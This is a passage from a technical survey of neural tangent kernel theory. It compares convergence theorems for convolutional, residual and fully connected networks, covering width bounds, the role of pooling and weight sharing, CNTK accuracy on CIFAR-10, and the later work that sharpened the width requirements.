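A convolutional layer with m independent filters and p positions has mp neurons, but neurons that share a filter are not independent. Averages over the layer therefore come within about 1/√m of their limits, and adding positions does not improve this rate.

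Sharing also enlarges the kernel recursion. Fix two inputs xᵢ and xⱼ, and let K⁽ʰ⁾(α, β) be the large-m limit of the inner product between layer h's output for xᵢ at position α and its output for xⱼ at position β. Channel r applies the same Gaussian vector wᵣ to both patches, so the two numbers it receives have covariance

S(α, β) = Σ_κ K⁽ʰ⁻¹⁾(α+κ, β+κ),

where κ runs over the s offsets within a patch. In a plain convolutional layer, the activation then gives

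K⁽ʰ⁾(α, β) = c·E[σ(u)σ(v)],

where u and v are Gaussians with this covariance. Their variances come from the same formula, applied to each input paired with itself. A fully connected network needs one number per layer for each pair of inputs, but a convolutional one has a p by p matrix.

### The theorem for smooth activations

Du, Lee and colleagues take their residual network and replace every matrix product with a convolution. If P(x) denotes the matrix whose columns are the p patches of x, the layers are

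x⁽¹⁾ = √(c/m) σ(W⁽¹⁾P(x)) and x⁽ʰ⁾ = x⁽ʰ⁻¹⁾ + (τ/√m) σ(W⁽ʰ⁾P(x⁽ʰ⁻¹⁾)) for h from 2 to L,

with the residual scale τ of order 1/L as before. Zeros pad the image at its edges, so every layer has p positions. There is no pooling, meaning that the network never merges the values at different positions into one. Instead, the output is f(x) = Σ_α a_α·x_α⁽ᴸ⁾, with a separate output weight for every channel at every position. Gradient descent trains all the weights on the squared loss.

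The images have length one as vectors of pixels, the labels are bounded, and λ₀ is the smallest eigenvalue of the limiting kernel matrix. As before, q is the failure probability. Theorem 7.1 requires

m ≳ max{ n⁴/(λ₀⁴L⁶), n⁴/(λ₀⁴L²), n/q, n² log(Ln/q)/λ₀² } · poly(p)

and a step size of at most order λ₀L²/(n²·poly(p)), where poly(p) is a polynomial that the paper does not spell out. The guaranteed rate is the same as in the fully connected theorems, a factor of 1 − ηλ₀/2 per step.

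The factors of p have several sources. An image of length one has its length spread over its patches, so the proof can guarantee only that some patch has a squared length of at least 1/p. The output weight matrix also has p times as many entries as before, so the gradients that reach the lower layers can be larger.

The proof treats the patch size s as a constant, but s can make the bounds much larger. Each position belongs to up to s patches, so collecting patches can multiply the norm of a signal by √s, and the spectral norm of a random m by sm weight matrix is about (1 + √s)√m. For softplus with c = ½ in τ = c/L, the bound on how far weight changes spread through the layers grows from e² ≈ 7.4 in the fully connected residual network to e¹² ≈ 160,000 with 3 by 3 patches, though it still does not depend on depth.

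The first term in the theorem's width condition is never larger than the second. The proof's estimates give n²/(λ₀²L²) for the second term, as in the fully connected case, so the printed term looks like a mistake. This is harmless, because the printed term is larger and also covers the correction for the movement of the first and output layers. The step size still needs that correction, and should be of order λ₀/n² up to factors of p. The printed definition of the limit matrix also omits a factor τ² that appears in the finite-width formula, and the theorem makes sense only if λ₀ includes that factor.

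### Images that the network cannot fit

Du, Lee and colleagues prove that λ₀ is positive for the fully connected networks whenever no two inputs are parallel. They give no such proof for the convolutional network, and a small example shows that the same condition is not enough there.

With 3 by 3 patches, the last hidden layer's output at position α depends only on pixels within L steps of α. The output f is a sum over positions, so it is a sum of functions that each depend on one window of the image. Suppose that the windows are too small to contain both the left and the right edge. Build four images with the same middle, using one of two patterns, A or D, on the left edge and one of two patterns, B or C, on the right. Every window contains at most one of the two edges, so for any weights

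f(AB) − f(AC) − f(DB) + f(DC) = 0.

If AB and DC have label 1 and the other two images have label 0, the same combination of the labels equals 2, so the loss cannot fall below ½, however many channels the network has. The four gradients satisfy the same relation, so λ₀ = 0 and the theorem gives no guarantee, even though no two of the images are parallel.

On 32 by 32 images, this can happen in any such network with up to 15 hidden layers. With 16 or more, some window covers the full image, so the obstruction disappears. A fully connected last hidden layer also removes it, because every neuron in that layer can combine information from both edges.

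### The theorem for ReLU networks

In the network that Allen-Zhu and colleagues study in Theorem 7, the first layer and the hidden layers up to L − 1 are convolutional, while the last hidden layer and the output layer are fully connected. The network has no skip connections. If the width is at least k times some polynomial in n, L, p and 1/δ, where k is the number of outputs and δ the data separation, gradient descent and SGD both bring the squared loss below ε. The number of steps is a polynomial in n, L and p, times log(1/ε)/δ². The paper does not give the exponents of these polynomials.

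Allen-Zhu and colleagues adapt their proof for fully connected networks. They say that they sketch only the differences to keep the paper short, and that they accept losing polynomial factors in L and p.

The squared length of the signal at position α is now close to 1/s times that of its patch in the layer below. Summing over all positions gives the same total as in the layer below only if each position belongs to exactly s patches, so the paper assumes this and ignores what happens at the edges of the image. The bound on how much a product of consecutive layers can stretch a vector is now of order L instead of √L.

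The convolutional proof needs a new source of randomness to bound the number of sign changes. In the fully connected proof, few neurons start near zero because every neuron receives a Gaussian input of about the same size. In a convolutional layer, if a patch is blank, all m channels receive exactly zero there, and a tiny change in the weights below can switch any of them on. Allen-Zhu and colleagues therefore add a small random bias to each neuron in the convolutional hidden layers, scaled by δ²/(100L), which is 10⁻⁵ for δ = 0.1 and ten layers. The bias spreads the inputs out enough for the fully connected argument to apply, and the number of sign changes is still at most mω^(2/3) times a polynomial in L and p.

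The proof must also show that the convolutional layers keep different images apart. The paper redefines separation by taking, at each position, the part of one image's output vector that is perpendicular to the other's, and summing the squared lengths over positions. The sketch does not check that separated images meet this condition after the first layer, and some do not. Take two images that each have the same two isolated bright pixels, with the first pixel twice as bright as the second in one image and half as bright in the other. They are far apart as vectors, but every patch of one is a multiple of the matching patch of the other, so the new measure is zero. Adding a constant entry to every patch would fix this.

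Once the images are separated at layer L − 1, the earlier lower bound on the gradient carries over unchanged because the last hidden layer is fully connected.

The paper indexes the weights of a convolutional layer by position and does not require them to be equal across positions. As stated, the theorem is therefore about locally connected layers, which have a separate filter at every position. The estimates could probably be redone position by position for shared filters, with further factors of p, but the paper does not do this.

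### Comparing the assumptions

| | Theorem 7.1 (Du, Lee and colleagues) | Theorem 7 (Allen-Zhu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | Smooth, such as softplus | ReLU |
| Skip connections | Yes, with τ of order 1/L | No |
| Last hidden layer | Convolutional | Fully connected |
| Output weights | One per channel and position, trained | Fully connected, kept at random values |
| Same filter at every position | Yes | Not stated |
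| Bias | None | Small and random in the convolutional hidden layers |
| Image edges | Zero padding | Ignored |
| Condition on the images | λ₀ > 0, not derived from the data | Separation δ |
| Loss | Squared | Squared; other losses by extension |
| Algorithm | Gradient descent | Gradient descent and SGD |
| Width | n⁴/(λ₀⁴L²) and smaller terms, times poly(p) | Polynomial in n, L, p and 1/δ, times k |

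Neither theorem covers the convolutional networks that engineers commonly use. Most of these use strides, so some layers compute outputs only at every second position and the image shrinks as it passes through the network. The analysis of random initialization by Du, Lee and colleagues allows the number of positions to vary between layers, but their skip connections copy the input unchanged, which requires that number to stay constant.

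Most image networks also use pooling. Max pooling keeps the largest value in each small block of positions, and global average pooling replaces each channel with its average over the whole image.

Batch normalisation is harder to fit into the framework. It rescales each channel using the mean and variance over a batch of training images, so the prediction for one image depends on the others in the batch. The error recursion treats f(xᵢ) as a function of xᵢ and the weights alone, so it would need a new derivation. Neither theorem covers the networks whose loss surfaces Allen-Zhu and colleagues plotted, which were VGG19 and residual networks with 32 and 110 layers.

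### Weight sharing and pooling at infinite width

Without pooling, weight sharing has no effect on the limiting kernel. The finite-width kernel matrix in Theorem 7.1 is a sum over channels r and over pairs of positions α and β, and each term contains the product a_{rα}a_{rβ} of two output weights. These weights are independent with mean zero, so the terms with α ≠ β average out as m grows. Only the same-position terms survive:

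H∞ᵢⱼ = τ² Σ_α S(α, α)·E[σ′(u_α)σ′(v_α)],

where u_α and v_α are the Gaussian inputs to a channel at position α for the two images.

In the recursion, S(α, α) depends only on the same-position entries K⁽ʰ⁻¹⁾(α+κ, α+κ), so entries for pairs of different positions never enter the final kernel. Weight sharing affects only those entries, since using independent filters at each position would make the inputs at different positions uncorrelated but leave everything at a single position unchanged. A locally connected network therefore has the same limiting kernel as a convolutional one, and in the infinite-width limit gradient descent trains both in the same way.

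Novak and colleagues proved the corresponding fact in 2019 for the Gaussian process that describes the outputs of an infinitely wide random network. They pointed out that finite convolutional networks trained by SGD do benefit from weight sharing, so the infinite-width limit loses this practical benefit.

Global average pooling brings the effect back. The output averages over the p positions with the same output weights v at each, f(x) = (1/p) Σ_α v·x_α⁽ᴸ⁾/√m in the notation of *Tensor Programs II* (2020), which derives the tangent kernels of very general architectures. The products of output weights at different positions no longer average to zero, so all p² pairs of positions contribute to the tangent kernel.

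Suppose a ReLU network without biases receives an image of a small object on a black background, and a copy with the object moved far enough that no window contains both places. Black regions produce zeros in every layer. Without pooling, the kernel between the two images is therefore zero, and training on the first does not affect the prediction for the second. With global average pooling, and with the object away from the edges in both images, the kernel between them equals the kernel of the first image with itself, and the two always receive the same prediction.

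*Enhanced Convolutional Neural Tangent Kernels* (2019) proves that global average pooling is equivalent to augmenting the training data with all translations of every image. To see why, suppose shifted images wrap around at the edges. The kernel without pooling, evaluated between xᵢ and a copy of xⱼ shifted by κ, sums the entries for the position pairs (α, α+κ). Averaging over all shifts κ covers every pair of positions, which gives the kernel with pooling.

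With pooling, a convergence theorem would also have to assume that no training image is a wrapped-around shift of another. If two such images had different labels, no weights could fit both, and λ₀ would be zero.

### The convolutional tangent kernel on CIFAR-10

In *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (2019), Arora, Du, Hu, Li, Salakhutdinov and Wang showed how to compute exactly the tangent kernel of an infinitely wide convolutional network, which they call the convolutional neural tangent kernel (CNTK). Kernel regression with the CNTK gives the predictions the infinitely wide network would make after training on the squared loss, so the network's test accuracy can be measured without training any network.

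The algorithm follows the recursion above layer by layer, along with a matching one for the derivatives σ′. Global average pooling changes only the last step, where the algorithm averages over all pairs of positions instead of summing the same-position entries. In the pooled version, the first and last layers keep their random weights. Their weight matrices are much smaller than the others, so training would change them more in relative terms, which could substantially change the kernel.

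With pooling, the computation is large. A 32 by 32 image has 1,024 positions, so each pair of images requires about a million covariances per layer. The 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 form about 1.25 billion pairs, so the full computation requires roughly 10¹⁵ covariances per layer.

The kernel's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was within 6 to 7 percentage points of the corresponding finite convolutional network's, and the best kernel reached about 78 per cent. This was a strong result for a fixed kernel, which learns no features from the data. But the gap suggests that finite networks gain something from training that the kernel regime does not capture, even though the convergence theorems guarantee zero training loss in that regime.

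*Enhanced Convolutional Neural Tangent Kernels* then raised the accuracy of kernel methods on CIFAR-10 to 89 per cent, matching AlexNet, the convolutional network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition. It added mirror images to the training data, passed the images through a single convolutional layer built from random image patches, and used local average pooling, which averages over small shifts instead of all of them. The kernel that reached 89 per cent corresponds to training only the last layer of an infinitely wide network, which is a convex problem. High accuracy on CIFAR-10 therefore does not by itself show that training the hidden layers helped.

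### Later results

Later work on convolutional networks has mostly addressed other questions, and convergence theorems for deep convolutional networks of finite width appear to be few. *Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis of Deep Narrow Neural Networks* (2022) studies the infinite-depth limit with a fixed number of channels. Its convolutional network has three channels per layer, 3 by 3 filters, ReLU activations and global average pooling, and its inputs are images with positive pixel values. The analysis relies on a special initialization in which some biases start at large positive or negative constants. It covers pooling, which both 2018 theorems leave out, but it does not establish how deep a finite network must be for the result to hold.

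The "rate of convergence" in *Analysis of the rate of convergence of an over-parametrized convolutional neural network* (2024) is statistical. It is how fast the classification error on new images approaches the best possible value as the number of training images grows, whereas the theorems above concern convergence over training steps.

Bounds on the smallest eigenvalue are more advanced for fully connected networks than for convolutional ones. Nguyen and colleagues give tight bounds for deep ReLU networks at infinite and finite width. A comparable bound for the network in Theorem 7.1 would have to account for the patches, since the four-image example shows that distances between whole images do not determine whether λ₀ is positive.

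## When the kernel stays constant: limit theorems for any depth and architecture, 2018 to 2026

The theorems for deep, residual and convolutional networks in the previous sections bound the change in the kernel matrix at a finite width. Other results describe the kernel as the width goes to infinity. They cover more architectures and allow larger step sizes, but most do not give a width that is large enough for the conclusion to hold.

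### The limit theorem of 2018

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler studied fully connected networks of any depth in the NTK parameterisation. All weights and biases start as standard Gaussians, and gradient flow trains all of them. Their first theorem concerns the random start and needs only a Lipschitz activation. As the hidden layers become infinitely wide, the tangent kernel converges in probability to a deterministic kernel, given by a recursion over the layers:

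Θ⁽ʰ⁺¹⁾ = Θ⁽ʰ⁾ · Σ̇⁽ʰ⁺¹⁾ + Σ⁽ʰ⁺¹⁾, starting from Θ⁽¹⁾ = Σ⁽¹⁾.

For two inputs, Σ⁽ʰ⁾ is the covariance of the values that a neuron in layer h receives, and Σ̇⁽ʰ⁺¹⁾ is the expected product of σ′ at two Gaussian variables with that covariance. The last term comes from training the newest layer of weights, and the product term from training all the weights below it.

The second theorem concerns training and also requires σ to have a bounded second derivative, which excludes the ReLU. It assumes that, for a fixed training time T, the integral of ‖e(t)‖ from 0 to T stays bounded as the widths grow. Then, as the widths go to infinity, the kernel stays at its limit throughout the interval from 0 to T, so the errors follow the linear equation de/dt = −H∞e, where H∞ is now the matrix of the full limiting kernel.

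The proof shows where this condition comes from. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler add up the scaled norms of all the weight matrices and layer outputs, and the distances they have moved, in one quantity A(t). They then show that

dA/dt ≤ (1/√m) · Q(A) · ‖e(t)‖,

where Q is a fixed polynomial and m the smallest width. The factor 1/√m slows A down in wide networks. If the integral of ‖e(t)‖ stays bounded, A does not move at all in the limit, and neither does the kernel. For the squared loss and a finite T the condition always holds, because the error never grows under gradient flow and the integral is at most T‖e(0)‖.

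In experiments, Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler found that the kernel of a ReLU network of width 500 grew visibly within 200 steps, while at width 10,000 it stayed almost fixed. They also found that narrow networks fitted a target on MNIST digits faster than wide ones. They suggest that the growth of the kernel may explain this, since scaling the kernel has the same effect as scaling the step size by the same factor.

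### Whether the limit theorem proves convergence

Du, Lee and colleagues hold that this result does not establish convergence to a global minimum. Allen-Zhu and colleagues say it does for networks of infinite width. The two statements are compatible because Du, Lee and colleagues are referring to finite networks.

In the infinite-width limit, the kernel is positive definite for distinct inputs on the unit sphere, so the solution e(t) = exp(−H∞t)e(0) decays to zero. But this does not imply that any finite network reaches zero loss. Suppose the loss of a network of width m followed e⁻ᵗ until it reached 1/m and then stayed there. The loss would stop falling at time ln m, which exceeds any fixed T once m is large enough. The loss curves would therefore converge to e⁻ᵗ on every finite interval, consistent with the theorem, although every finite network stops at a positive loss.

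Extending the theorem to infinite time requires a bound on the integral of ‖e(t)‖ over all times, and the bound T‖e(0)‖ fails because it grows with T. Exponential decay of ‖e(t)‖ would give a bound of order ‖e(0)‖/λ₀, but proving that decay requires the kernel to stay well-behaved at all times. Finite-width proofs resolve this circularity by showing that small movement and fast decay support each other.

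The theorem still has a weaker consequence for finite networks. For any target loss ε, there is a time T at which the limit has a loss below ε. A wide enough network also gets below ε by time T, with high probability. The required width may grow as ε shrinks, and the theorem gives no bound on it.

A second restriction is that Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler send the widths to infinity one after another, starting with the first hidden layer. Strictly, their result covers only networks in which each layer is far wider than the next, although they expected it to hold when all widths grow together.

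### Staying close to the linearisation for all time

Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, removed both restrictions for the squared loss. Their hidden layers have equal widths, or widths in fixed proportion. The training inputs are distinct, the activation and its derivative are Lipschitz, and the limiting kernel matrix has a smallest eigenvalue λ₀ > 0 and a largest eigenvalue λ_max. The step size has to satisfy

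η < 2/(λ₀ + λ_max).

With probability as close to 1 as desired, a wide enough network then satisfies, at every step k,

‖e(k)‖ ≤ (1 − ηλ₀/3)ᵏR₀ and ‖H(k) − H(0)‖ ≤ 6K³R₀/(λ₀√m).

Here R₀ bounds the initial error, and K depends on n, L and the initial variances but not on m. The step-size bound is close to the stability limit 2/λ_max of the error recursion, so it allows far larger steps than the finite-width theorem for smooth activations does.

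The linearisation of the network is its first-order Taylor expansion around the initial weights, f_lin(x) = f₀(x) + ∇f₀(x)·(w − w₀). When gradient descent trains both models from the same start, their predictions on any input of length at most one differ by at most order 1/√m at all times. The network's errors e(t) follow the changing kernel matrix H(t), while the linear model's errors follow the fixed matrix H(0), so the two sets of errors drift apart at a rate of at most ‖H(t) − H(0)‖·‖e(t)‖. The errors decay exponentially, and the linear dynamics also damp any existing gap. The total gap on the training set is therefore at most of order ‖e(0)‖/λ₀ times the largest change in the kernel, and that change is of order 1/√m.

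The proof gives an explicit condition on the width, m ≥ (18K³R₀/λ₀²)². But m must also exceed three thresholds that have no formula, beyond which the initial output, the gradients and the initial kernel are close enough to their limiting behaviour. Lee and colleagues also did not track how K depends on n and L. The theorem therefore proves that a sufficient width exists but does not give its value.

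In experiments, the approximation also worked for networks far outside the theorem. Lee and colleagues trained a wide residual network with 1,024 channels on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, using the squared loss and SGD with batches of 8, momentum 0.9 and a step size of 1.0. They trained its linearisation the same way, and the loss and accuracy curves of the two agreed closely. The theorem does not cover the network's ReLU activations, batch normalisation or average pooling. In their tests, the gap between network and linearisation grew with the dataset size n and shrank with the width m.

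Whether the kernel stays constant also depends on the loss. Under the cross-entropy loss, some outputs grow without limit instead of settling at a target. Lee and colleagues found that the gap between a narrow network and its linearisation could become large late in training.

### How fast the kernel really changes

The bound of order 1/√m on the change in the kernel is too pessimistic. Lee and colleagues trained ReLU networks with three hidden layers on 128 MNIST images for 131,072 steps at various widths m, and the change in the kernel shrank at a rate close to 1/m. Huang and Yau proved this rate for smooth activations under gradient flow in *Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks and Neural Tangent Hierarchy* (2019).

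They derived the hierarchy of kernel equations that Li, Luo and Yip later used for residual networks. If K⁽ʳ⁾ is the kernel that takes r inputs, so that K⁽²⁾ is the tangent kernel, the equations are

dK⁽ʳ⁾(x₁, …, xᵣ)/dt = (1/n) Σⱼ K⁽ʳ⁺¹⁾(x₁, …, xᵣ, xⱼ) eⱼ.

The factor 1/n appears because Huang and Yau average the loss over the examples, which slows their clock by a factor of n.

The higher kernels are small in a wide network. Up to logarithms, K⁽ʳ⁾ is at most of order m^(1−r/2), so K⁽⁴⁾ is at most of order 1/m. This bound allows K⁽³⁾ to be of order 1/√m, but a symmetry makes it smaller at initialization. Reversing the sign of all the output weights reverses the sign of f, and therefore of K⁽³⁾, which is a product of three factors of f and its derivatives. Both signs are equally likely, so K⁽³⁾ has mean zero at initialization, with fluctuations of order 1/m. It then changes at a rate of order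 1/m, so at time t both K⁽³⁾ and the rate of change of the tangent kernel are at most of order (1 + t)/m.

This gives the required width by a short calculation. Training to a loss of ε takes a time of order n/λ, up to logarithms, where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the full kernel matrix at the start. Over that time each entry of the matrix changes by about (n/λ)²/m, and the whole n by n matrix by at most n times as much. Keeping this below λ requires

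m ≳ n³/λ³,

compared with n⁴/λ₀⁴ in the theorem of Du, Lee and colleagues. The eigenvalue is also more favourable, because Huang and Yau use the kernel of all the layers, whereas Du, Lee and colleagues use only the last hidden layer's part.

However, the exact condition on m contains a factor ln²(n/ε), because the proof has to control the kernel for longer when the target loss is smaller. No fixed width therefore guarantees convergence to zero loss, which is the objection that Du, Lee and colleagues raised against the first version of the ReLU theorem. Huang and Yau also treat the depth as a constant and assume that the smallest eigenvalue is positive. Their condition on the data is much stronger than separation, because any small group of inputs must be linearly independent, with singular values bounded away from zero. This rules out even three inputs in a common plane.

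Huang and Yau also showed that one can cut the hierarchy off at an even p by holding K⁽ᵖ⁾ at its initial value. The resulting finite system approximates the network's predictions at a fixed time with an error of order m^(−p/2). For p = 2 the tangent kernel is constant, and the system is the linearisation. For p = 4 the system describes how the kernel changes, with an error of order 1/m². Running it would take a lot of memory and computation, since K⁽⁴⁾ has n⁴ values on the training set, or 100 million for 100 examples.

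### The Hessian argument

Lee and colleagues remark that their proof works for any architecture with two properties. The tangent kernel at the random start must converge to a positive definite limit, and the gradient of f must change slowly as the weights move. In the NTK parameterisation, moving the weights by some distance may change the gradients by at most a constant times that distance divided by √m. (The printed lemma for this parameterisation omits the factor 1/√m, but the bound on the kernel needs it.)

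*On the linearity of large non-linear models* (Liu, Zhu and Belkin, 2020) explained why wide networks have the second property. The tangent kernel is constant exactly when the network's output f is linear in its weights. The deviation from linearity depends on the Hessian of f with respect to the weights, not the Hessian of the loss. If the norm of this Hessian is at most ε in a ball of radius R around the initial weights, the gradient of f changes by at most εR within the ball. Each entry of the kernel is an inner product of two gradients of order 1, so it changes by at most order εR.

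A network with one hidden layer and a single number x as input has output f = (1/√m) Σᵣ aᵣσ(wᵣx), where each aᵣ is fixed at +1 or −1. The calculation for this network takes two steps.

1. The derivative with respect to wᵣ is aᵣσ′(wᵣx)x/√m. The gradient has m such entries, each of order 1/√m, so its length is of order 1.
2. A second derivative with respect to two different neurons is zero, so the Hessian is diagonal, with entries aᵣσ″(wᵣx)x²/√m. The norm of a diagonal matrix is its largest entry, so the Hessian norm is of order 1/√m.

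In a network with 10,000 neurons, the gradient has 10,000 entries of about 0.01, which combine to give a norm of about 1. The Hessian is diagonal, also with 10,000 entries of about 0.01, but its spectral norm is only about 0.01 because the spectral norm of a diagonal matrix is its largest absolute entry.

A deep network's Hessian is not diagonal, so the argument needs a more general form. For each hidden layer, Liu and colleagues consider the vector of derivatives of the output with respect to the layer's neurons. They prove that the largest entry of these vectors controls the Hessian norm, while their Euclidean length controls the gradient. In a wide random network the output depends only slightly on each neuron, so the length is of order 1 and the largest entry is of order 1/√m, up to logarithms. The Hessian norm is therefore of order 1/√m throughout a ball of any fixed radius. Liu and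 colleagues prove this for fully connected, convolutional and residual networks with smooth activations, and for mixtures of these, with m the smallest width of any hidden layer. Their bound contains the Lipschitz constant of a layer raised to the power 2L, so it can grow exponentially with the depth L.

In the NTK parameterisation with width m, each weight moves by only about 1/√m during training, but the whole weight vector must travel a distance that does not shrink with the width. To fit any training example x with label y, it must travel at least |f(x) − y| divided by the largest gradient norm. Liu and colleagues conclude that small movements of individual weights, the usual explanation of lazy training, cannot be why the kernel is constant.

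### Networks whose kernel does change

The kernel of a wide network can change during training if a non-linear function φ is applied to the output f. The new network φ(f) has the same weights as f, and its kernel on a single input x is φ′(f(x))² times that of f. During training, f(x) moves from its random initial value to the value that fits the label, so φ′(f(x)) changes by an amount that does not depend on the width. The Hessian of φ(f) contains the extra term φ″(f)∇f∇fᵀ, whose norm is of order 1 because the gradient has length of order 1.

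Liu and colleagues tested this on 60 synthetic points in three classes, with widths from 30 to a million. They trained a network ending in a softmax, which turns its outputs into class probabilities, and computed the kernels before and after the softmax along the same path of the weights. As the width grew, the kernel before the softmax became nearly constant, while the kernel after it changed substantially at every width.

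A narrow layer inside a wide network has a similar effect. Suppose one hidden layer has a single neuron with output b. Everything above it is a random non-linear function of b, which acts like φ above. Since b moves by order 1 during training, the gradient changes too. For one such network, Liu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the Hessian norm stays above a positive constant however wide the other layers are. In their experiments, where the other hidden layers had 10,000 neurons, the change in the kernel fell roughly like one over the square root of the narrow layer's width.

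These networks can still train to zero loss. If |φ′| is at least some ρ > 0 everywhere, the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix of φ(f) is at least ρ² times that of f. Liu and colleagues deduce that gradient descent converges at a linear rate for a wide enough network. For example, if φ(z) = z + ½ sin z, then φ′ lies between ½ and 3/2. A diagonal entry of the kernel matrix can then change by a factor of up to nine during training, but the guaranteed rate is only a factor of four lower than for f. A sigmoid output does not meet the condition, because its slope tends to zero.

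Convergence therefore requires the kernel's smallest eigenvalue to stay positive, and a constant kernel is only one way to ensure this. The requirement is the PL condition again, which in its general form compares the squared gradient with the gap between the loss and its minimum. *Fit without fear* (2021) notes that this makes the condition non-local and so hard to check at a given point. If the network can fit all the data, the minimum is zero, and the condition at each point depends only on the kernel matrix there.

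Liu and colleagues' paper on loss landscapes shows that the Hessian bound then gives the inequality in a whole ball. For one hidden layer, the n by n kernel matrix changes by at most order nR/√m in a ball of radius R. If this is at most half of the initial smallest eigenvalue λ, every point of the ball satisfies ‖∇Φ‖² ≥ λΦ. Gradient flow from the centre then travels at most √(2/λ)·‖e(0)‖, which is of order √(n/λ). Setting R to this distance gives m ≳ n³/λ³, or 10⁹ neurons for n = 100 and λ = 0.1. This bound has the same power as Huang and Yau's, but needs no condition on the target loss.

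### Tensor Programs and general architectures

The other property on Lee and colleagues' list is that the kernel converges at random initialization. Greg Yang developed the Tensor Programs framework to avoid proving this separately for every architecture. A tensor program is a list of instructions that generates vectors of length m from random matrices and earlier vectors. One kind of instruction multiplies a vector by a random matrix W or its transpose, and another applies a function to each coordinate. A network's forward pass and the backward pass that computes its gradients are both tensor programs.

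As m grows, the coordinates of every vector in the program behave like independent draws from one distribution, determined by the program's instructions. If x and x̃ do not depend on Wᵀ, the coordinates of Wx and Wx̃ are jointly Gaussian, with covariance equal to the average product of the coordinates of x and x̃. The backward pass is harder to analyze because it uses the transposes of the same matrices, so it is not independent of the forward pass. *Tensor Programs II* shows that the limiting kernel can still be computed as if the two passes were independent if the output weights are independent of everything else, have mean zero and do not appear elsewhere in the network. The paper uses this result to prove that the tangent kernel has a deterministic limit for essentially any standard architecture, including recurrent networks and transformers.

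*Tensor Programs IIb* (2021) extends the result from random initialisation to training. After a few steps of SGD, a weight matrix equals its random initial value plus a sum of outer products of vectors that the program has already computed. A fixed number of training steps can therefore be written as one program without new random matrices. Taking m to infinity in this program shows that, in the NTK parameterisation, the predictions follow gradient descent with the fixed limiting kernel.

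This universality of the kernel does not extend to global convergence. The number of steps stays fixed while the width grows, so the earlier objection about finite training time applies here too. The limiting kernel may also be singular, as it is for the four images that a convolutional network with small windows cannot fit. Convergence to zero loss needs a separate proof that λ₀ is positive for the architecture and the data.

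One also cannot derive a sufficient width from a pure limit theorem. The theorem holds whether the kernel at width m differs from its limit by 1/√m or by 1/ln m. For a difference of 0.01, the first rate requires 10⁴ neurons and the second about 10⁴³.

### Explicit bounds from 2026

Two papers from 2026 give rates of this kind for fully connected networks. *Wide neural networks with general weights* (Celli, 2026) bounds the distance between the distribution of the network's initial output and its Gaussian limit. For Lipschitz activations the distance is of order 1/√m, with explicit constants, and the weights need not be Gaussian as long as enough of their moments are finite. This quantifies the first of the three thresholds in the proof by Lee and colleagues, the one that controls the initial error. The bound still goes to zero if the depth grows with the width, but only up to order (log₂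 m)^(1/3), which is about 2.7 at a width of one million. Celli obtains a much smaller bound, of order L/m, in special cases such as a ReLU network with Gaussian weights on a single input, so the restriction on depth is partly due to the generality of the method.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Generalization Bounds for Smooth Deep Neural Networks*, compare a trained network with its limiting kernel. The activation has to be bounded, with bounded first and second derivatives, so tanh qualifies and softplus does not. The inputs have length one, gradient descent trains the hidden layers on the squared loss averaged over the examples, and a symmetric initialization makes the initial output zero. Let f_T be the network after T steps and g_T the result of running gradient descent with the limiting kernel for equally many steps. The mean squared difference between their predictions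 on new inputs is then at most of order

C^L · d · (ηT)⁴/m,

where C depends only on the activation. For SGD the power of ηT rises to five, and the sampling noise adds a term of order η. The bound needs no assumption on λ₀. One ingredient is a proof that the finite kernel at the random start is within order 1/√m of its limit for all pairs of inputs at once, whereas earlier work on deep ReLU networks had obtained a rate of about m^(−1/6).

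The bound gets worse as training goes on, unlike that of Lee and colleagues, which holds for all time. Training to a small loss takes ηT of order n/λ₀, so the width must be well above C^L·d·n⁴/λ₀⁴ for the bound to guarantee that the two models agree at the end. The 2018 theorem for smooth activations has the same power of n/λ₀ and the same exponential dependence on depth.

Zhou and colleagues instead use the bound to transfer guarantees about test error from kernel regression to networks, which allows early stopping. In a typical case where the target function lies in the function space of the limiting kernel, gradient descent runs for about √n steps, stopping long before the training loss would have to be near zero. At a width of order n^(5/2)·d·C^L, the excess test error is then of order 1/√n, the best possible rate under the same assumptions.

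## Reducing the required width, 2019 to 2026

The November 2018 theorems guarantee convergence only if every hidden layer has at least order n⁴ neurons for smooth activations, or n²⁴ for the ReLU. Later papers lowered these exponents. Some sharpened the estimates, while others changed the problem by making only one layer wide, training the output weights as well, or choosing an initialization that suits the proof.

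### A sharper gradient bound and a shorter path

Zou and Gu worked in nearly the same setting as Allen-Zhu and colleagues and reduced the width for gradient descent on deep ReLU networks to order

m ≳ n⁸L¹²k/δ⁴,

up to logarithms, where k is the number of outputs and δ the data separation. The number of steps fell from order n⁶L²/δ² to n²L²/δ, times log(1/ε).

Part of the gain comes from the lower bound on the gradient. Allen-Zhu and colleagues used only the example with the largest error and the roughly δm/n neurons that start near zero on it. But every example has such a group of neurons, and the groups cannot overlap, because a neuron in one group is far from zero on all the other examples. Adding up all n groups gives

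‖∇Φ‖² ≥ c·(δm/(kn))·Φ,

which is n times the earlier bound.

The rest of the reduction comes from a better estimate of how far the weights move. Allen-Zhu and colleagues bounded the length of each step and summed the bounds. A tighter estimate is possible if ‖∇Φ‖² ≥ μΦ along the path. Under gradient flow, √Φ then falls by at least ½√μ for every unit of distance the weights move. Since √Φ cannot become negative, the total distance is at most 2√(Φ(0)/μ). The table shows the results, omitting constants and logarithms.

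| Quantity | Allen-Zhu and colleagues | Zou and Gu |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound on ‖∇Φ‖²/Φ | δm/(kn²) | δm/(kn) |
| Distance the weights travel | n³√k/(δ√m) | n√k/√(δm) |
| Distance at which the proof still works | δ³/(n⁹L⁶) | δ^(3/2)/(n³L⁶) |
| Resulting width | n²⁴L¹²k/δ⁸ | n⁸L¹²k/δ⁴ |

The expected decrease per step, η‖∇Φ‖², must exceed a correction for neurons that change sign. This correction is proportional to ‖∇Φ‖, a factor that Allen-Zhu and colleagues had replaced with its upper bound. Keeping the factor makes the correction smaller, so the allowed distance grows.

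Zou and Gu's proof for SGD with batches of b examples requires a width of n¹⁷L¹²k/(b⁴δ⁸). The path argument relies on the loss falling at every step, which random batches do not guarantee.

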